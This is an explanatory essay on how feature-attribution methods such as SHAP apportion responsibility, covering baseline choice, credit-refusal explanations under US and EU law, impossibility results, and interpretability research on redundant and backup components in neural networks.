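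The best argument for a summary whose shares add up to the whole comes from cases where nobody can observe the mechanism. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data it uses, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. The paper assumes that the comparison between groups is fair and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer.

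Even then, the data can't show what happened in one worker's body. By their formulas, the chance that this worker's cancer needed both exposures is between 67% and 79%, and the chance that either would have been enough is between 0 and 12%. Luo and colleagues split responsibility equally between the two exposures in both situations, and assign all of it to one exposure when only that one mattered. The average shares are then exact: 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for background causes.

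We can't tell from the data for how many workers either exposure was enough, but the equal split gives smoking the same share whatever that number is. Suppose there is one more such worker. To match the observed risks, there must also be one more who needed both exposures, one fewer affected only by smoking and one fewer affected only by asbestos. Because the equal split treats AND and OR alike, smoking gains two halves and loses a whole, so its share stays the same. Chockler and Halpern's measure lacks this advantage, so smoking's average degree of responsibility could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.91.

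But shares don't have to sum to 100% to have this property. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the worker would have avoided cancer by not smoking is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or about 85%. For asbestos it is about 79%. These figures are also exact, but sum to 164% because many of the cancers required both exposures. A tribunal dividing compensation could use the 52% and 46%, while a doctor explaining whether quitting smoking would have helped needs the 85%.

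A share can be a poor guide to action even when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the input's share is the whole 2. This is the maximum score, so any change to x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the share that a higher x would raise it.

In practice, people treat these shares as more than summaries. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Someone making that decision may need to know whether the model would behave the same way if it lost an input, but the shares are the same either way.

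## Shares compared with what?

Even in case 1, where the inputs don't interact, the shares depend on the baseline. The bankruptcy contributed 3 compared with an applicant who has a clean record, but 0 compared with one who has also been bankrupt.

Both comparisons use the same model and the same applicant. Critics of complete attribution therefore ask whether a share describes the decision at all, or mostly the comparison somebody chose.

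### One model, several baselines

Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has been bankrupt and ignores earlier defaults. Of every 100 applicants, 10 have been bankrupt and 10 have defaulted, including 5 who have done both. The bank refuses an applicant with both records. The Shapley values for that refusal are:

| Comparison | Bankruptcy | Default | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant with a clean record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
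| One applicant with a bankruptcy but no default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants, treating the records as unrelated | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All applicants, using what one record reveals about the other | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The top two rows use baseline SHAP with different reference inputs, and the third uses interventional SHAP. The bank refuses 10 applicants in 100, so the average output is 0.1. The bankruptcy raises the output to 1, and the default doesn't change it.

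The last row shows conditional SHAP. Half the people who have defaulted have also been bankrupt, so if the default comes first, the expected output goes from 0.1 to 0.5, and the bankruptcy then adds 0.5. If the bankruptcy comes first, it adds 0.9 and the default adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.7 for the bankruptcy and 0.2 for the default.

So the default gets a share of 0.2 even though the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model, and in the conditional game the default adds 0.4 when it comes first. Each of the four rows satisfies Shapley's axioms for a different game built from the same model.

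Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi drew attention to this problem in 2019 and favoured comparing with a single reference input. Janzing and colleagues defended the interventional average the same year.

The conditional version is also useful. A mortgage broker who knows only that a client has defaulted is right to expect a 50% chance of refusal, and the 0.2 reflects that information. But the 0.2 would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the bank's model uses defaults.

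### Two ways to pick the reason for a refusal

US lenders face the same choice when they tell people why they didn't get a loan. Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they can compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed.

Suppose a lender awards points for income and credit history, and the pass mark is 45.

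| | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Shortfall against those who barely passed | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The main reason for the refusal is income if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but history if the comparison is only with those who barely passed. The averages are plausible, since people with modest incomes may need a good history to pass.

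Each set of shortfalls is complete, because it sums to the applicant's total shortfall. SHAP would produce the same numbers with minus signs if the lender used the matching group as the baseline. The model only adds up points, so its inputs do not interact. None of the usual axioms favours one reason over the other.

The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of one of these methods. Lenders may calculate the averages while developing the scoring system or while using it, so the main reason could change only because different people started applying.

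The commentary requires lenders to disclose every factor that was a principal reason. With two factors, a lender could list both and avoid the problem. But it also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In a system with thirty factors, the choice of comparison could determine which four the applicant hears about.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The main changes concern disparate-impact liability, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The current commentary still contains both methods.

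Either comparison is defensible. The applicant wants to know what separated them from an approval, and comparing them with people who barely passed seems closer to answering that. But this comparison can give poor advice. If the applicant improved their history to 24 points, the average for those who barely passed, their total would be 44 and the lender would refuse them again. If they instead raised their income to 30 points, the average for all applicants, they would reach 45 and pass. The most useful explanation requires no averages and is simply that ten more points from either factor would have been enough.

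### What European law requires

The EU's highest court has suggested giving people this kind of explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the court as case C-203/22.

In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that EU data protection law requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

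Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes that complex formulas are not enough either. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The judgment doesn't prescribe an attribution method, and the remark about different data is a suggestion. A company can follow that suggestion without choosing a group of other customers as a baseline, but it has to choose which changes to consider. Telling someone that they would have passed with twice their income is accurate but may not help them much.

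Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affects a person. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the Act's high-risk list in Annex III includes systems for scoring individuals' credit.

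The date from which borrowers can use this right is less clear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

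Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't obviously cover it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. A borrower who invoked Article 86 today could therefore expect an argument about whether it applies yet. The right that the court recognised in C-203/22 comes from data protection law and applies either way.

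### One share for opposite behaviours

An applicant who reads that their income added 20 points to their score will probably assume that earning more would raise it further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't justify this assumption.

One-feature models are enough to show why. Suppose three models score applicants on income alone, and each model's score follows a straight line between the points in the table. The applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline is someone who earns £20,000.

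| | Score at £20,000 | At £35,000 | At £40,000 | At £45,000 | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | +20 |
| Model B | 30 | 55 | 50 | 45 | +20 |
| Model C | 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 0 |

Income gets a share of +20 in models A and B, but a pay rise would help the applicant in A and hurt them in B. Income's share is 0 in model C, even though C behaves identically to A for anyone earning between £35,000 and £45,000, so a share of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

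With only one feature, the credit does not have to be divided. The problem is that completeness ties the feature's share to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, and the baseline may be far from any change the applicant could make.

The general construction works in the same way. Choose any behaviour for the model near the applicant's actual value, and choose any share. Then raise or lower the model's output further away until its average over the baseline is exactly what that share requires. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible under two assumptions:

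- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the range is enough.
- The models under consideration include ones with the chosen behaviour inside that range and simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

Linear models do not satisfy the second assumption. A straight line that rises between the baseline and the applicant also rises at the applicant, so one can work out the line's direction from the share.

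The theorem uses linearity to handle models with more than one feature. In Bilodeau and colleagues' definition, linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature must get the share it would have had alone. Conditional SHAP doesn't satisfy this when features are correlated. For example, it gave a share of 0.2 to a default that the model didn't read. The theorem's conclusion still applies to conditional SHAP, though, because in a one-feature model it gives the same shares as the other versions of SHAP.

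### What "no better than guessing" means

Suppose someone sees only the share of +20 and has to say whether a pay rise would help. If they say yes 80% of the time, they will be right about model A 80% of the time and about model B 20% of the time. If they say yes more often, they do better on A and worse on B by the same amount, so the two rates always sum to 100%, as they would if the person ignored the share and tossed a coin.

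Bilodeau and colleagues state this in the language of hypothesis tests. Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer across all the models that fit one hypothesis, such as "the output rises". Sensitivity is the lowest chance across all the models that fit the rival hypothesis. For any way of reading the shares,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and guessing already achieves equality.

This claim is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that the sign of a SHAP value is wrong half the time in practice. The models people train might rarely look like model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't limited to contrived models.

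One calculation uses very simple functions of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under a condition on the baseline, between 25% and 50% of the time the share at x = 1 has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small increase in x. A user who relied on the sign would do better than a coin toss on average but still make many mistakes.

The other is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether higher values raised the output on average. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the answer little better than chance. They did about as badly at finding the features that the output was unusually sensitive to.

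Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as its slope, sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. So dropping completeness and the baseline helps with some questions about small changes, but doesn't make attributions reliable in general.

Income's share in model B correctly shows that the applicant scores 20 points more than someone on £20,000. A defender of SHAP could say that the method isn't at fault, because people who want to know about a pay rise are asking a different question. But researchers do use Shapley values to judge the effect of changing an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. As model C shows, a share of zero can't support that conclusion by itself.

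Their remedy is to choose a precise question and answer it by running the model many times. Running the model on the same applicant with slightly higher incomes shows whether a pay rise would help. For the applicant in case 3, three runs are enough to show that both records must be removed.

This requires access to the model, and broader questions take more runs. Someone also has to specify how large a change counts and which other facts stay fixed. But anyone who reads the question can see these choices, whereas a reader of a SHAP chart may not know which baseline produced it.

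### High scores for irrelevant features

The baseline can also give a large share to something that made no difference to the decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. Its classifier works like a burglar alarm that sounds if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors detects movement. One night the alarm is armed but no sensor detects movement, so it stays silent.

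The alarm being armed had nothing to do with its silence, because with no movement it would have been silent whether armed or not. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. Here the only such set consists of the three quiet sensors. If any one of them had detected movement, the alarm would have gone off.

In the baseline, all 16 combinations of the four inputs are equally likely. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16, so the shares must sum to 0 − 3/16.

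| | Armed | Each quiet sensor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +0.172 | −0.120 | −0.1875 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest share in absolute terms because the alarm never sounds when it is unarmed. If we know nothing about the sensors, learning that the alarm is armed doubles the chance that it will sound, from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value counts this increase toward the feature's share even though the sensors turned out to be quiet.

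Being armed made a noise more likely and the quiet sensors made it less likely, so one might argue that the arming's positive share doesn't credit it with the silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the result because the arming could neither produce tonight's silence nor end it. They also find many other functions in which an irrelevant feature has a larger share than a relevant one of the same sign.

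To see how common such results are, they checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features that don't always return the same answer. In 99.67% of these functions, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero share for at least one combination of feature values. An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in 61.72% and, as in the alarm example, outscores every other feature in 1.90%.

These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because a function is counted if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 possible inputs. In the same data, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in about 10% of individual decisions and scores highest in fewer than 0.2%. An error in one decision out of ten would still be serious for a bank, though real models and applicants may not resemble functions and inputs chosen at random from this set.

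A different baseline removes the problem for the alarm. If we compare tonight with a night when the alarm was armed and one sensor detected movement, that sensor's silence tonight gets a share of −1 and everything else gets 0. These shares explain why the alarm rang that night but not tonight. They leave out the other two sensors, although movement at either would also have set off the alarm tonight.

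Marques-Silva and colleagues later kept the Shapley formula but replaced the averages. In one version, v(S) is 1 if the facts in S guarantee the actual output, and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, a set has the value 1 only if it contains all three quiet sensors, so each sensor gets 1/3 and being armed gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0 under this rule, because adding it to a set never changes whether the set guarantees the output.

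This change makes the shares match the logical definition of relevance without needing probabilities. The shares still depend on which inputs the modeller counts as possible, because a fact can guarantee an output only relative to a set of possible cases. The change also doesn't distinguish AND from OR, because the shares still sum to 1 and interchangeable inputs still get equal shares.

### When equally good models disagree

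A bank could usually have trained several other models that predict defaults just as well as the one being explained, and they may rely on different features. This is especially likely when features are collinear, meaning they are strongly correlated and carry much of the same information.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which often have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If a bank trains its model twenty times with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first in about half the models and debt-to-income first in the rest.

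They prove that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for all the models.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with shares that sum to a total.

A ranking of features can't always be complete, stable and faithful. Suppose income scores higher in one model and debt-to-income scores higher in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking then has to put income first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the model in which debt-to-income scores higher.

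Correlation between features makes the disagreement likely. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping the two inputs in any accurate model produces an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. On a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that a pair of such features changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

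The size of the gap between the two scores depends on the type of model. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weights towards zero, tends to keep one of the features and drop the other. Boosted trees, which build each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, rely more on whichever feature they use first. In theory, that feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation. The ratio is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but in Caraker and colleagues' tests at that level, boosted trees used the first feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other. Random forests train their trees independently, so the gap shrinks as they add trees.

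The theorem applies to any scores, whether or not they sum to a total, so it isn't an argument against complete attribution in particular. If two models rank two causes' responsibility in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. Changing the baseline doesn't reliably help. Caraker and colleagues show that conditional SHAP has the same problem when the two features have equal causal effects.

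One remedy for unstable feature rankings is to train many models, average each feature's scores across them, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. With at least 25 models, the order of a pair of features reportedly changes less than 1% of the time. The ranking is no longer complete, because interchangeable features are left tied.

Averaging over many models is a good way to find out which features are useful for predicting defaults, but a poor way to explain a refusal. The bank used one model to refuse the applicant, and the CFPB's commentary requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An average over 25 models could put debt-to-income level with income even if the bank's model hardly used debt-to-income. Caraker and colleagues say that a compliance report naming income as the main factor is a coin flip, because it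 might have named debt-to-income if the model had been retrained. But if the bank's model relied on income, the report is correct about that model, even though the random seed influenced which model the bank ended up with.

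## Backup mechanisms inside neural networks

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, even though simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life. If so, examples like two assassins who fire at the same moment, or two stones thrown at one bottle, are relevant to AI even if they seem contrived. It also matters that complete shares come out the same for AND and OR, which would do little harm if real models rarely contained redundant causes.

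Running a model on more inputs can't show whether a decision was overdetermined or one cause preempted another. Suppose a bank's software refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a default. It might read both records and refuse if it finds either, or it might check for a bankruptcy first and read the default only if there is none. Both programs give every applicant the same answer, so no score based only on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. When an applicant has both records, the refusal is overdetermined if the software reads both. If the software stops at the bankruptcy, it never reads the default, so the bankruptcy preempts it.

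Telling the two apart requires a variable that records which cause acted, like the hits in Halpern and Pearl's treatment of Suzy and Billy. Neural networks contain many candidates for such a variable. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know a network's causal structure exactly and can read or overwrite any value in it, which is hardly ever possible outside neural networks. The difficulty is that a network has an enormous number of parameters, most of which have no obvious meaning.

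Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next word or part of a word in a text. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. Researchers can therefore estimate how much one of these components adds directly to a logit. They can also ablate the component, replacing its output with zero, an average or its output on another text, and measure how far the logit falls.

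### What single-component tests miss

Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose either of two neurons alone can raise a third neuron's activity from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1. Ablating either one lowers the activity by only 0.1, so a researcher might dismiss both, even though ablating both together would lower it by 1.

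Mueller's evidence that this is common is mostly indirect. For example, engineers can prune networks without losing much performance. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, as in case 1, so each can be detected on its own.

Another problem is that effects need not pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, neuron A can strongly affect neuron B, and B can strongly affect the output, yet ablating A can leave the output almost unchanged because another mechanism cancels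 the effect.

Earlier researchers looked for the components that continue numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. They found one that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller searched for whatever changed that component's activity and found a chain of components leading to it. Some detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect rising sequences. An explanation that included every such link would be too long to read, so Mueller recommends keeping only some of them.

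### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers had already found components that seemed to stand in for others. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small picks the next word after openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. Three of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output.

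To check for backup heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The gap between the logits for Mary and John shrank by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had made up for the loss, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name.

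McGrath and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model, when it recalled facts. For each of 1,209 prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed much more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the researchers replaced the output of a layer in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backups.

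Mueller classifies both findings as preemption, with the ablated component in Suzy's role and the backup in Billy's. McGrath and colleagues ask which of the two is responsible for the answer, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation could help. Halpern's approach points to the layer that acted in the intact network, because it allows us to hold the later components at their actual outputs.

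Mueller also says that in cases of preemption, ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because ablating the main component would not change the output either if the backup were perfect. In practice, the compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that when a network compensates for 70% of a loss, the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see.

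### Backups or counterweights?

Later work has made the comparison with Billy look less apt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families, on general text instead of one narrow task. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the remaining 0.3. The models partly compensated in this way for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

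Perhaps 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step in which the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before calculating the logits. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains without any other component taking over.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does. They claim that ablating a component also removes the opposition it was already getting from other components, and that this looks like a backup switching on. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a later component always subtracts half of what the neuron adds. The net effect is 2. Ablating the neuron removes its 4 but also the 2 that the later component subtracted, so the logit falls by only 2. The network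 seems to have repaired half the damage, although no other component has taken over the neuron's role.

A single ablation can't test this, because it compares a signal's normal strength with only one other. Ahmad and colleagues therefore gradually varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most in each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough to trigger it, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout.

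Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

A counterweight is active in every run, unlike Billy's stone, which never touches the bottle. So these results count against treating self-repair as preemption, at least for the components that fit the rule. But they cover only one true-or-false task and one small circuit, and three of the ten heads in that circuit did not fit the rule. They also don't make ablation a more reliable measure, since it understates a neuron's direct contribution whether a backup switches on or a counterweight stops opposing it.

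Compensation may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) progressively ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where those heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. In the smallest model (410 million parameters), the rest of the network made up for slightly more than the whole drop. In the largest (12 billion), about 0.38 logits of the drop remained.

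One reason is that the smaller model has more opposition that can weaken when another component is ablated. Some heads lower the score of whichever name is leading. In the undamaged model, their effect equals about 25% of the gap between the two names at 410 million parameters, but only about 5% at 12 billion. Gupta and colleagues saw the same overall trend in a second family of models, OPT. If the trend holds for much larger models, ablating a single component would be more informative in those models than the early findings suggested. But Gupta and colleagues studied one task, in models far smaller than today's best.

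### Ablation and restoration

Researchers can also run the test in the other direction, by restoring a component instead of removing it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain both tests with a pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and save every component's output. This is the normal run.
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save those outputs too. This is the corrupted run.
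3. To ablate a component, repeat the Colosseum run but insert the component's output from the Louvre run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the component was necessary.
4. To restore a component, repeat the Louvre run but insert its output from the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Rome", the component was sufficient.

Ablating a component thus corresponds to the removal score for an input, and restoring one corresponds to the addition score. The table shows the output when two components, A and B, feed into it in different ways. In the last row, B is a perfect backup, which supplies the answer only when the prompt is normal but A's output is missing.

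| | Normal run | A ablated | B ablated | Corrupted run | A restored | B restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, 3A + B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A, with B as backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the output requires both components A and B (AND), ablating either one breaks it, but restoring only A in a corrupted run does nothing because B still has its corrupted value. If either component is enough to produce the output (OR), ablating only A does nothing because B still works, but restoring either one recovers the output. If the output is the sum of the two components' contributions, ablating or restoring either one changes it.

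Ablation gives the same results for the backup as for OR, but restoration gives different results. Restoring B means inserting its output from the normal run, and because B was idle in that run, nothing changes. In this idealised case, restoration can therefore distinguish preemption from overdetermination, which no test of inputs and outputs could do.

Restoration can also make a late component seem solely responsible for an output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Ablating either word, the head or the neuron disrupts this completion. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved output already reflects the earlier steps.

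### Sorting connections into AND, OR and sum

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the two tests together to classify a network's edges, the connections from one component to another. They prove that both tests recover every edge of a sum, but that of the two tests, only ablation recovers every edge of an AND gate and only restoration recovers every edge of an OR gate. An edge that both tests find therefore belongs to a sum, one that only ablation finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only restoration finds belongs to an OR gate.

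A search that leaves each unimportant edge ablated does slightly better than testing each edge separately. For an OR gate with inputs A and B, ablating A doesn't change the output, so the search discards A. Ablating B as well then breaks the output, so the search keeps B. It finds one of the two causes, and which one depends on the order of the search.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges and three tasks:

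- naming the indirect object, as in the sentence about Mary and John
- completing a range of years, such as "from 1517 to 15", with a later year
- choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves".

Researchers checked the labels on the indirect-object task by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For sums, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

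They also cut whole circuits out of the model. Cutting out a circuit found with both tests hurt performance more than cutting out one of the same size found by ablation alone, evidently because removing the ablation-only circuit left working alternatives in place. However, when they ran the circuits on their own, the two kinds reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well in most cases. A researcher who checked only whether a circuit could do the task would probably not notice that it was missing these alternatives.

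The proportions of the three gates depended on how Chen and colleagues searched. A step-by-step search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and sum edges. A method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients found far fewer OR edges. A method that learns which edges to keep found few AND or OR edges and many more sum edges. Since the model and tasks were the same, we can't use these figures to determine how common overdetermination is in GPT-2.

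The method also assumes that the circuits found by ablation and by restoration should be about the same size. If one is much larger, the method mislabels some sums as AND or OR. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the number of edges found only by ablation must equal the number found only by restoration, so similar counts of AND and OR edges partly result from this assumption.

The jobs of the connected heads are more convincing evidence. In the indirect-object circuit, AND gates mostly combined heads that do different jobs, while OR gates mostly combined heads that do the same job, as expected if those heads were interchangeable. This is the most direct evidence here of something like overdetermination in a language model. Some of these cases could still be preemption, because a main component with a perfect backup also fails the ablation test and passes the restoration test. Sums contributed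 the most to the output, which fits Mueller's remark that effects in networks are usually additive.

### Redundancy in a model of cells

The largest figure for redundancy comes from Kendiukhov's (2026) *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, a study of Geneformer, a model trained on about 100 million records of gene activity in single cells. The components were features, patterns of activity that a second network had extracted from Geneformer's layers. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In most groups, all three features came from a single biological process, such as cell division.

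Kendiukhov ablated the features singly, in pairs and all three together, and measured the effects on features in the last layer. Of 5,000 results for the groups of three, 94.1% were less than additive, meaning that the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the three separate effects. Another 5.8% were additive, and 0.14% were more than additive.

Kendiukhov interprets the less-than-additive effects in Geneformer as massive redundancy, but overdetermination should produce more-than-additive effects under ablation. In case 3, which is overdetermined, the removal scores sum to 0, yet removing both inputs changes the output. In case 2, which is an AND, the removal scores sum to twice the joint effect, so the joint effect is less than additive. The Geneformer results look more like case 2, or like a chain in which an early feature acts through later ones. If the three features in a group were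 true spares, removing the last one should also do the most damage, but in most of the groups, ablating the third feature after the other two changed almost nothing.

The measure itself makes a "less than additive" result likely, because it compares the size of the joint effect with the sum of the sizes of the separate effects, ignoring their directions. Suppose ablating one feature lowers a target by 2 and ablating another raises it by 1. If the effects simply add, ablating both lowers the target by 1, but the measure compares 1 with 3 and classes the result as less than additive.

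Even with a better measure, the percentages might not carry over to language models. They come from eight groups of features in one model, tested on one cell line. Kendiukhov notes that nobody has repeated the experiment on other single-cell models. The experiment also measured effects on internal features, not on the model's predictions. The groups mostly contained features with similar biological roles, whereas the AND gates in GPT-2 mostly combined heads with different roles.

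### Why not ablate every combination?

Ablating components together would reveal many of the redundant causes that single ablations miss. This is practical for small groups. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. But there are about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads, and even the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit form about 67 million sets.

Networks have far more features than heads. Kendiukhov took 17.7 hours on a laptop to ablate 4,065 features from one layer of Geneformer one at a time, using 20 cells for each. Those features form about 8.3 million pairs and 11.2 billion triples. At the same speed, ablating every pair would take about four years, and ablating every triple would take more than 5,000 years.

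One shortcut is to ablate a component already known to be important and then test the others again, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. This finds backups with little compute. It works less well for overdetermination, because ablating either cause alone doesn't reveal that it is a good place to start. Restoration can identify where to start, and running both ablation and restoration only about doubles the work.

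Researchers can also use the weights to decide where to look for backups. Ahmad and colleagues found that a component tends to respond more strongly to a neuron when the component's input weights line up with the neuron's output, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across their four models. Mueller suggests also using more varied data. A neuron that detects geography and one that detects politics may both promote country names, so they may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but not on a broader one.

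Greedy searches make one choice at a time instead of testing every combination. The search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output, finds the edges that matter there, and works backwards through the components they come from. The number of tests grows with the number of edges rather than the number of combinations, but a search that relies on ablation alone can still miss part of an OR gate.

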